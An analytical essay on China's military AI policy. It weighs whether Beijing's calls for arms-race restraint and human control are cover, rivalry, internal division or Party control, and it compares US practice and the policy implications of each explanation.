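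One argument that China is following a separate course is that the PLA's modernization has its own timetable. The Central Military Commission set the 2027 goal internally in late 2019, and the leadership announced it the next year. The 2035 goal is to basically complete modernization, and the 2049 goal is to have a "world-class" force. The PLA turns 100 in 2027, and the People's Republic does in 2049. An American programme announced in 2023 can't have caused any of these goals.

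Beijing set its timetable for its own reasons, but it measures the result against the United States. The Department of War believes the 2027 goal includes a "strategic counterbalance" against the United States, mainly through nuclear weapons. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), identifies matching or exceeding the American military by mid-century as the PLA's most ambitious goal.

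Beijing claimed Taiwan long before China or the United States had military AI, and it would want forces able to take the island even if the Americans stayed out. That motive belongs in Richardson's *g*. But the PLA expects the Americans to intervene, so much of what it buys for Taiwan is meant for fighting them, which makes *g* and *k* hard to separate.

The Department of War wrote that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan" an invasion in 2027 and have no fixed timeline, according to The Washington Times (2026). These judgements are compatible, because an army can prepare for a war its leaders have not decided to fight.

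Some Chinese projects also have no obvious American model. Bresnick and colleagues found that American decision software is mostly for planning and managing forces, while the PLA also wants software to predict unrest and identify the political views of foreign populations. Those interests probably come more from the Party's domestic practices than from the Pentagon's example. However, the study compared Chinese tenders with publicly known American programmes, so it would miss any secret American equivalents.

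The word "race" therefore describes part of the competition, mainly under the sea, in space and in command networks. It is less apt for the PLA's general modernization, which would probably continue even if the American programmes ended. Chinese scholars do recognize the rivalry. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, writes that both countries consider AI a key factor in the future balance of military power.

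### The same measures applied to Washington

The United States is ahead in using AI in military operations. Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon has used it for intelligence analysis since 2017. American commanders also have Palantir's Maven Smart System for targeting and for following events on the battlefield. American intelligence agencies wrote in their 2026 threat assessment that AI had influenced targeting in recent conflicts, "marking a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare". The PLA did not fight in those conflicts. If using AI to choose targets shows a disregard for restraint, there is stronger evidence of it in the United States than in China.

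The Pentagon has also bought the kinds of software that its report on China lists as Chinese developments. The report describes PLA investment in AI for decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns. DefenseScoop (2025), covering the report, noted that the Pentagon was giving its own personnel commercial AI tools, one of which draws on live posts from the social network X. The Pentagon promised users a "decisive information advantage".

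Spending comparisons depend on the method. The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington defence consultancy, estimated that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, $6 billion more than the United States. It used purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. If a frigate cost $500 million to build in China but would cost $1 billion in the United States, this method would value it at closer to $1 billion. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026), other researchers dispute the calculation, and Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, accused the consultancy of exaggerating the threat.

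Total American military spending was $954 billion in 2025, nearly three times SIPRI's figure for China. The United States spends a larger share of its total than China does on running and maintaining existing forces, so the totals overstate the American lead in spending on new weapons. Neither comparison separates out AI. For the PLA's AI spending, CBS News still had to cite CSET's extrapolation from 2020 contracts.

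Neither the Pentagon's rule on human judgement nor China's call for human control sets a minimum level of human involvement. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy on 9 January 2026 declaring that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly, though the budget did not reflect this. Western analysts would treat a similar order from China's Central Military Commission as leading evidence of Chinese recklessness.

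The Pentagon has also resisted limits that the American AI company Anthropic tried to set. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, that Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. By Remler's account, a Chinese company in the same position could not refuse in public or sue, as Anthropic did, so outsiders would probably not know if any had objected to what the PLA wants from their models.

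Buying military AI does not by itself show that China is hypocritical, because the United States buys it too. Hypocrisy requires a conflict between what a government says and what it does. That gap is wider for China, which warns against arms races while arming, than for the United States, which says it intends to win. But the United States could close its own gap by no longer talking about human judgement, and that would not make its weapons any safer.

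## Four explanations of the gap between words and purchases

There are four possible explanations for why China warns against arms races while it arms. Many American writers go no further than hypocrisy, which this section calls cover. The other three are rivalry (the warnings are sincere, but competition overrides them), division (the people who issue the warnings are not the ones who buy the weapons) and Party control (the caution is about who commands the army).

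Hardly any analyst holds only one of these explanations. Kania raised cover, division and Party control in a single 2018 article on the Geneva talks, and Allen moved partway from rivalry towards cover between 2019 and 2022. Cover has the most outspoken supporters, while division has few and Party control has almost none in a pure form. The table shows what to expect if each explanation were true.

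| | Diplomacy | Tenders | Exports | Military writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | Proposals that win praise and leave the PLA free | Whatever is useful, with no sign of restraint | Autonomous weapons, as soon as buyers want them | Treaties discussed as tools against rivals |
| Rivalry | Interest in limits that bind both sides and that China can check | Whatever is useful, especially against American strengths | Some reluctance to spread the most dangerous weapons | Fear of a race, and greater fear of losing it |
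| Division | Vague texts that no buyer has to follow | Many separate orders that ignore the diplomats' terms | Firms advertising what diplomats condemn | Officers and diplomats using different definitions |
| Party control | Support for human command, little interest in how many weapons states own | Tools for central command and for watching the troops | Indifference to how foreigners use the product | Insistence that commanders and the Party decide |

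### Cover

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes this case most bluntly. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They argue that Beijing strongly prefers arms control on AI because it intends to cheat. American institutions would enforce a treaty on American companies, while the Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They add that China is behind in advanced models and the hardware that runs them, so a rule that slowed everyone else would help it catch up. They cite Germany under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as precedents.

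Others describe a gentler motive, reputation. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Beijing wants to show leadership while Washington withdraws from the bodies that set AI norms, and hopes to win developing countries over to its state-centred view of technology. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, list three international initiatives that China launched between 2023 and 2025. They point out that Chinese diplomacy earns China a good name in much of the world, even if it is more performance than substance. They write mainly about civilian AI, but the point also applies to weapons.

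The most damaging fact comes from Allen's 2022 CSIS paper *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, which revealed that the PLA had refused two Pentagon requests to discuss the risks of military AI. Chinese officials were meanwhile publicly calling for such discussions, and foreigners were giving them credit for it. As an example, Allen cited a book by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge that treated Chinese diplomacy on the subject as encouraging. Allen asked what incentive China had to take part in a real dialogue when it was already benefiting from proposing one. Three years earlier, he had been unwilling to call Chinese officials insincere.

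There is a precedent in cyberspace. Kania noted that China denounced American "cyber hegemonism" and called for cooperation while the PLA built up offensive cyber forces. In 2017 China reportedly rejected the final report of a UN expert group on information security, which contributed to the collapse of that process.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, reaches a similar verdict about the official talks of May 2024. He writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Americans sent technical experts to describe shared dangers, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about controls on chip exports. He concludes that Beijing values such talks as a way to get technology. McGuire was not a neutral observer, since the policy was his own, but his account of the chip complaint is easy to believe because Chinese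 officials often make the same complaint in public.

McGuire agrees with Dodge and Hochberg that Beijing would not keep a serious promise, but they disagree about whether it wants to make one. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an agreement and cheat. McGuire reports that leading PLA strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and partly blame the Soviet Union's decline on its concessions. Strategists who hold these views would rather not sign at all.

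China's record fits McGuire's account better. China stayed out of the last two REAIM declarations, abstained on the UN resolutions, and has proposed a ban that would cover almost no weapon that militaries want. A government that planned to cheat should have asked for the widest ban it could get, since the United States would comply and be constrained most, but China asked for the narrowest. The ban's five features suit a government that wants praise and freedom of action, but they would barely slow the United States down.

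The best objection to the idea that China's stated caution is cover for its purchases is that Chinese warnings about AI also appear at home. An essay in *Qiushi* about machines escaping control does not help China win votes at the UN, and engineers who write in Chinese that AI could upset nuclear stability are not writing for foreigners. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that a government can fear AI and still intend to break a treaty about it. That is correct, but it narrows their claim, because Chinese leaders would then be insincere only about the remedy and not about the danger.

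Americans have also used some of the arguments that look like stalling when Chinese diplomats make them. Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, warned in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020) that moving the discussion out of the Geneva expert group could make the problem worse. China told the UN much the same in 2024, though China, unlike Ford, had claimed to want a ban.

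Exports are weaker evidence that China's stated caution is a cover than supporters of that explanation assume. Allen wrote in 2022 that Chinese companies, some controlled by the military, were selling weapons openly advertised as capable of lethal autonomy. But the armed drones that China is known to have delivered are operated by crews on the ground, and the claims about the Blowfish originated with its manufacturer.

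### Rivalry

Allen remarked in his 2019 report for CNAS that states often lament arms races while joining them, which sums up this explanation. The wary state in the payoff table does both without being dishonest.

AI makes the wary state's position worse because outsiders can't tell what a country is doing with it. Kot (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, calls this problem low "distinguishability". Earlier writers attributed it to the technology, since the same chip can train a model for a shopping app or a missile. Kot also attributes it to how far private companies must obey the state in the country that owns the chip, and how closely civilian industry there works with the arms industry.

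Suppose a Chinese internet company wants to import 10,000 advanced chips for a shopping app. An American official can't be confident that the chips will stay with the app, even if the company is telling the truth, because Beijing can press companies to help and promotes military-civil fusion. If Chinese companies could easily refuse their government and seldom worked for the army, the official might reasonably approve the sale. Kot argues that doubts of this kind gradually weakened an American policy dating from the 1990s, which allowed exports for civilian use but not those that would directly strengthen the Chinese military. The United States then turned to country-wide limits, most notably on 7 October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. American officials called the measure a defence against Chinese military modernization. One analyst whom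 Kot quotes thought it was designed to "openly block" China from becoming an advanced economic peer, and Chinese leaders who read it that way had a new reason to move faster.

This explains well how two frightened governments can make each other worse. But Kot mostly traces how Washington came to see Beijing, so the thesis does more to explain American fear than to show that China is sincere. Kot also warns that a single case can't show whether the theory holds elsewhere.

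Paul Scharre of CNAS accepts the security dilemma but doubts that there is an arms race. As *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarizes his argument, AI is a general-purpose technology, not a countable weapon, and military spending on it is far below the abnormal growth that marks real arms races. This somewhat weakens the usual rivalry explanation, in which the race forces China to buy. If there is not much of a race yet, more of China's buying would be ordinary modernization, though its stated caution could still be sincere, because a government may fear a race that hasn't started.

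The PLA's refusal to talk is harder to explain. Limits on weapons can leave a state exposed, but a conversation about accidents carries very little risk for the wary state. A defender of Chinese sincerity could answer that a military that thinks it is behind may not want to reveal, even by the questions it asks, how far behind it is or which of its systems fail. McGuire unintentionally supports this defence when he writes that the risk of falling further behind the United States drives China's priorities on AI, since that is what the wary state fears most.

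The narrow ban is also awkward, because a government afraid of American autonomous weapons should want a treaty that covers some of them, and a ban limited to the five features would not affect American programmes. Ford's paper contains a possible answer, though he was defending American policy. Inspectors checking a broader ban would have to read the source code of the world's most advanced weapons to learn whether they can attack without a person. No major power would hand over that code, and any that did could change it the day after the inspection. It could also keep a person formally in charge while a second computer sent the order to fire. A sincere government might well conclude that a broad ban would bind only honest states, though Ford expected China to cheat.

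Rivalry does little to explain some of the purchases. Fear of the United States can explain software for finding submarines, but not portable deepfake equipment for Tibet. It also doesn't explain selling drones to Nigeria, unless one counts the money and experience the sales bring.

This explanation is also convenient for everyone involved. A commentary in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributes Washington's refusal to sign the REAIM text to its wish to keep a first-mover advantage and to write rules only with like-minded countries. Governments that blame the other side for their own weapons may be right, but an ambitious government would make the same claim.

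### Division

The explanations so far treat China as a single actor with one state of mind. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) openly reject that assumption in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*. They ask why China repeatedly supports a ban on autonomous weapons while defining them so narrowly that the ban would not cover uses of AI that China considers "beneficial". In their view, Chinese actors in the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy have competing ways of working, which lead to different ideas of how much human control is proper. These ideas pull the official position in different directions.

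Zhang (2025), in *Different fields, different appropriateness?*, finds something similar in Chinese AI governance more generally. People in security, technology and diplomacy form different views of what is appropriate, depending on what is at stake in their field and who dominates it, and these views compete to shape the position China takes abroad. Zhang picked China as a "least-likely" case because one would expect a one-party state to speak with a single voice. If competing views shape policy even there, they probably matter in other countries too.

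The two works state this explanation most clearly, and few others make it. Both are about how China forms its position, so they explain contradictions within official statements better than the gap between those statements and procurement tenders, though the argument can cover both without much difficulty.

China's institutions explain part of the gap. Allen pointed out in 2022 that the PLA belongs to the Party, while the foreign ministry belongs to the government. The ministry's diplomats can't easily speak for the army, and the two chains of command meet only near the top, in Xi. A diplomat in Geneva can therefore promise human control without consulting the officers who buy targeting software, and those officers don't have to read the promise.

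Chinese executives also warn about the risks of AI, and the military can still seek to buy it without anyone having lied. Jack Ma, then chairman of the internet company Alibaba, said at Davos in 2019 that global competition over AI could lead to war. Six years later, a PLA laboratory wanted American chips to run AI models, including Alibaba's.

Xi's power is the obvious objection to explaining the gap as poor coordination between diplomats and purchasing officers. He leads the Party, the state and the army, and he has removed most of his own Central Military Commission, so he could presumably make the two groups agree if he wanted to. In July 2026 he himself called for caution in Shanghai and for more unmanned weapons at the Politburo, within two weeks of each other.

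The military also repeats the cautious line. MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026) reports that Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, said in March that humans should stay in charge of military uses of AI. He warned against giving AI too much influence over decisions in war and against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. Meng Xiangqing said much the same in Singapore and, like the diplomats, wanted a treaty only once conditions were mature. Since soldiers and diplomats both attach this condition, which lets China put off a treaty, somebody probably coordinated their statements.

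Supporters can answer that the defence ministry mostly handles the military's dealings with foreigners and the press, while the Central Military Commission commands the troops. The split would then be within the military. Jiang was also responding to reports that American forces were using AI without restrictions, so his remarks carried no political risk at home. This may well be right, but if supporters treat every inconvenient statement as proof of one more faction, no evidence can count against their explanation. It could be tested by a case in which diplomats wanted to accept a limit and the PLA overruled them, or one in which Xi ordered buyers to follow a rule and they ignored it, but no such case is public.

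The division explanation fits the tenders, which include thousands of small orders from separate units. It also fits exports, since arms salesmen make whatever claims help them sell. Its prediction about military writing is the most doubtful, because the *PLA Daily* and the diplomats sound more alike than it implies.

### Party control

Lim comes closest to this last explanation when he argues that Xi's purges and Xi's hopes for AI both come from distrust of his officers. But Lim does not claim that "human control" is merely another name for the Party's control, and his counts from the *PLA Daily* are evidence against that reading.

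There is a strong case for a subtler explanation. In 2018, Kania thought the PLA was unlikely to deploy uncontrolled "killer robots", for reasons unrelated to treaties. Its command culture values centralized control, and it hesitates to let junior personnel, let alone machines, act on their own. She mentioned a Chinese chatbot that its operators took offline after it answered "No" when users asked whether it loved the Communist Party. A similar defect in a weapon would be a much bigger problem.

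A project at a PLA laboratory illustrates this kind of caution. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes software that holds supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. It has no command outside the laboratory because, under the principle that "the Party commands the gun", authority over the army belongs to the Central Military Commission. NBR found that PLA researchers list "political risk" alongside bias and unreliable data among the obstacles to using AI in command.

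Civilian rules show what Chinese regulators mean when they call a system safe. Wong and Fedasiuk describe a national standard under which developers sample 4,000 items from any source of training data and must stop using the source if more than 200 of them (5 percent) contain "illegal and negative" information. They write that model safety in China has so far meant the security of the regime first. If officials apply the same priority to weapons, their calls for "controllable" AI are sincere but have no bearing on how many drones the PLA buys.

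One explanation is that the Party's words and purchases are consistent, because it wants weapons it can control and as many of them as it can use. CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* argues that Xi wants a force that will follow the Party both in war and in domestic turmoil like that of 1989, when some in the military opposed the leadership's orders. It advises caution about crediting American policy with any influence on the purges.

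But Chinese officers also write about other risks. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed some 370 articles on military theory that the *PLA Daily* published in 2023. The articles acknowledged loss of human control, but also unreliable data, deliberate deception by an enemy, unintended escalation, and legal and ethical problems. If the Party cared only about obedience, it would have no need to discuss ethics with its soldiers. Loyalty also does not explain why Fu Ying, the academy's white paper and Sun Chenghao all specifically discussed arms races. Supporters of the Party-control explanation can reply that these were civilians with no say over the army, but that reply relies on the division explanation.

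A leadership obsessed with control should dislike drones that keep fighting after they lose contact, yet the PLA wants them, which seems to be a problem for this account as well. Kania noticed that the PLA seemed less troubled than others by having a person only supervise a weapon. One possible reason is that a Party leader fears disobedience more than error. A brigade commander can refuse an order or join a plot, while a swarm does what it was programmed to do, even when that is a mistake. This is speculation, but it would mean that the Party could be sincerely cautious and still buy autonomous weapons.

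### A calculation with invented numbers

The purchases don't even settle whether China is sincere. A small calculation, using only invented numbers, shows why.

A "sincere" state here is one that would accept a limit on military AI if it could be sure that its rivals kept to it. Suppose there are 100 sincere states and 100 insincere ones, and that 90 of the sincere states buy military AI anyway, out of fear, as do 95 of the insincere ones. Of the 185 buyers, 95 are insincere. Learning only that a state has bought military AI therefore raises the probability that it is insincere from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

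Now suppose that 40 of the sincere states and 80 of the insincere ones would propose a self-serving treaty definition. Of those 120 states, 80 are insincere, or 67 percent. The observer learns far more from one paper filed in Geneva than from all the tenders, because sincere and insincere states differ more in how they draft treaties than in how they buy weapons.

| What the observer sees | Sincere states that do it | Insincere states that do it | Probability of insincerity |
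|---|---|---|---|
| Buys military AI | 90 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 51% |
| Does not buy it | 10 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 33% |
| Proposes a self-serving definition | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 67% |
| The same, if sincere states often do it too | 70 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 53% |

The second row shows why a costly signal is valuable. The estimate would move by 17 points if a state held back from buying, but it moves by barely one point when a state buys.

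The last row depends heavily on guesses. Nobody knows whether only 40 percent of sincere states would write a self-serving definition. A sincere government might do so much more often if it feared secret violations or its lawyers wanted to keep their options open, and at 70 percent the definition would hardly count as evidence either. The 80 percent figure for insincere states is just as uncertain. An insincere state of the kind Dodge and Hochberg describe would prefer a broad ban that constrains the Americans, so the narrow ban should count slightly in China's favour.

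Another easy mistake is to count the same evidence twice. China used the five features in 2018, repeated them in 2022 and referred back to them in 2024. Officials who have adopted a position tend to repeat it, so the two later papers added little evidence about their motives. An observer who treated all three as independent signs would multiply the effect and arrive at 89 percent.

The starting point was also arbitrary. Someone who begins 80 percent sure that Beijing is insincere reaches 81 percent after seeing the purchases, or 89 percent after seeing the definition alone. For someone who begins at 20 percent, the figures are 21 and 33 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same facts and still disagree, which is roughly the situation in Washington.

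The most basic problem is treating the question as a choice between sincere and insincere. If the division explanation is right, there is no single decision-maker whose sincerity could be assigned a probability. If the Party control explanation is right, Chinese leaders are sincere, but about something other than what the observer is asking about.

### What each explanation implies for policy

Most of the people who explain the gap also want to advise the American government on it. CSET, CNAS, CSIS, the Council on Foreign Relations (where McGuire now works) and the American Enterprise Institute (where Wong and Fedasiuk do) all work on American policy, and several of the writers have held government jobs in the field. That doesn't make their research wrong, but the conclusion that China's motives are unclear is of little use in a study that must end in recommendations. The writers who stress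 division work mainly at universities. AI Now Institute's *Six Unexamined Premises Regarding Artificial Intelligence and National Security* goes further and accuses the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president until 2021, of helping to create the arms race it took for granted.

If the words are cover, treaties are traps. Dodge and Hochberg would deny China chips, cloud access, software and talent, and have the United States develop AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West's hold on the key supplies will weaken by half within five to ten years, and think strict controls could push that towards ten. (By their own account Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of their article where this appears, which they then edited.)

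Analysts who see China's stated caution as cover still make an exception for nuclear weapons. The commission, known as the NSCAI, wrote in its final report that Russian or Chinese commitments on autonomous weapons "likely would be empty ones", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. But it also urged Washington to seek promises from both countries that only people would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. China made that promise in Lima in 2024. McGuire considers it a sensible step but thinks nuclear weapons are the only case in which both governments would give up the advantages of AI.

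McGuire wants to limit talks to safety while applying "maximum pressure" through export controls. He puts the American lead in AI at eight months and thinks tighter controls could extend it to between 18 and 24 months. He expects that Chinese leaders would then give up on catching up and accept limits on both sides. He rejects waiting for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis. In his view, that crisis taught American and Soviet leaders a sense of responsibility, and Chinese leaders have had no similar experience. His plan is weak on verification. He says that an agreement with today's China would be impossible to verify, but he expects superior American models to catch violations later and doesn't explain how. A country two years behind would also have more reason to hide what it was doing.

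If the rivalry explanation is right, the pressure McGuire favors feeds the fear that drives Chinese purchases, and so does faster American adoption. The United States need not stop, since in the payoff table Washington has the same reasons to arm as Beijing. But talks would be more useful than supporters of the cover explanation suppose, and chip controls would have a drawback that their advocates leave out. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Stokes and Remler propose modest subjects for talks. The two militaries could work out what human control of nuclear weapons requires in practice, and what happens when an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target or one side's drone ship rams the other's. They concede that China has a poor record of keeping agreements, citing the 2015 deal on cybersecurity. But such talks would mainly help each side tell an accident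 from an attack, which is useful even if the other side is dishonest.

Supporters of talks disagree about how far the talks should go. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports a dialogue, voluntary norms and crisis channels but opposes any binding commitment. The industry analyst Paul Triolo proposes a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* treats even that as more than the next round of talks can deliver.

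If division explains the gap, the important question is whom to talk to. Allen concluded from the two refusals that nothing, including the foreign ministry's proclamations at the UN, can replace direct talks between the Pentagon and the PLA. Broad chip controls also look worse on this view, because they punish the companies and scholars who might argue for restraint along with the officers who place the orders. Narrow controls would spare those companies and scholars, but sellers can evade such controls more easily, and Kot's account shows why Washington lost faith in them.

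If the caution is really about Party control, Washington could reach an agreement more easily, but it would cover less. Beijing would need little persuading to keep people in charge of nuclear launches or to prevent machines from starting a war by accident, because it already wants both. It would see no reason to limit the number of its weapons, and American restraint would not change its mind. Chip controls could still slow its command software, but only slightly, because an existing model needs few chips to run. The purges would be a more urgent concern, because in a crisis the Pentagon would need to reach a Chinese officer with the authority to call off an attack, and in August 2026 the post of chief of the Joint Staff Department was empty.
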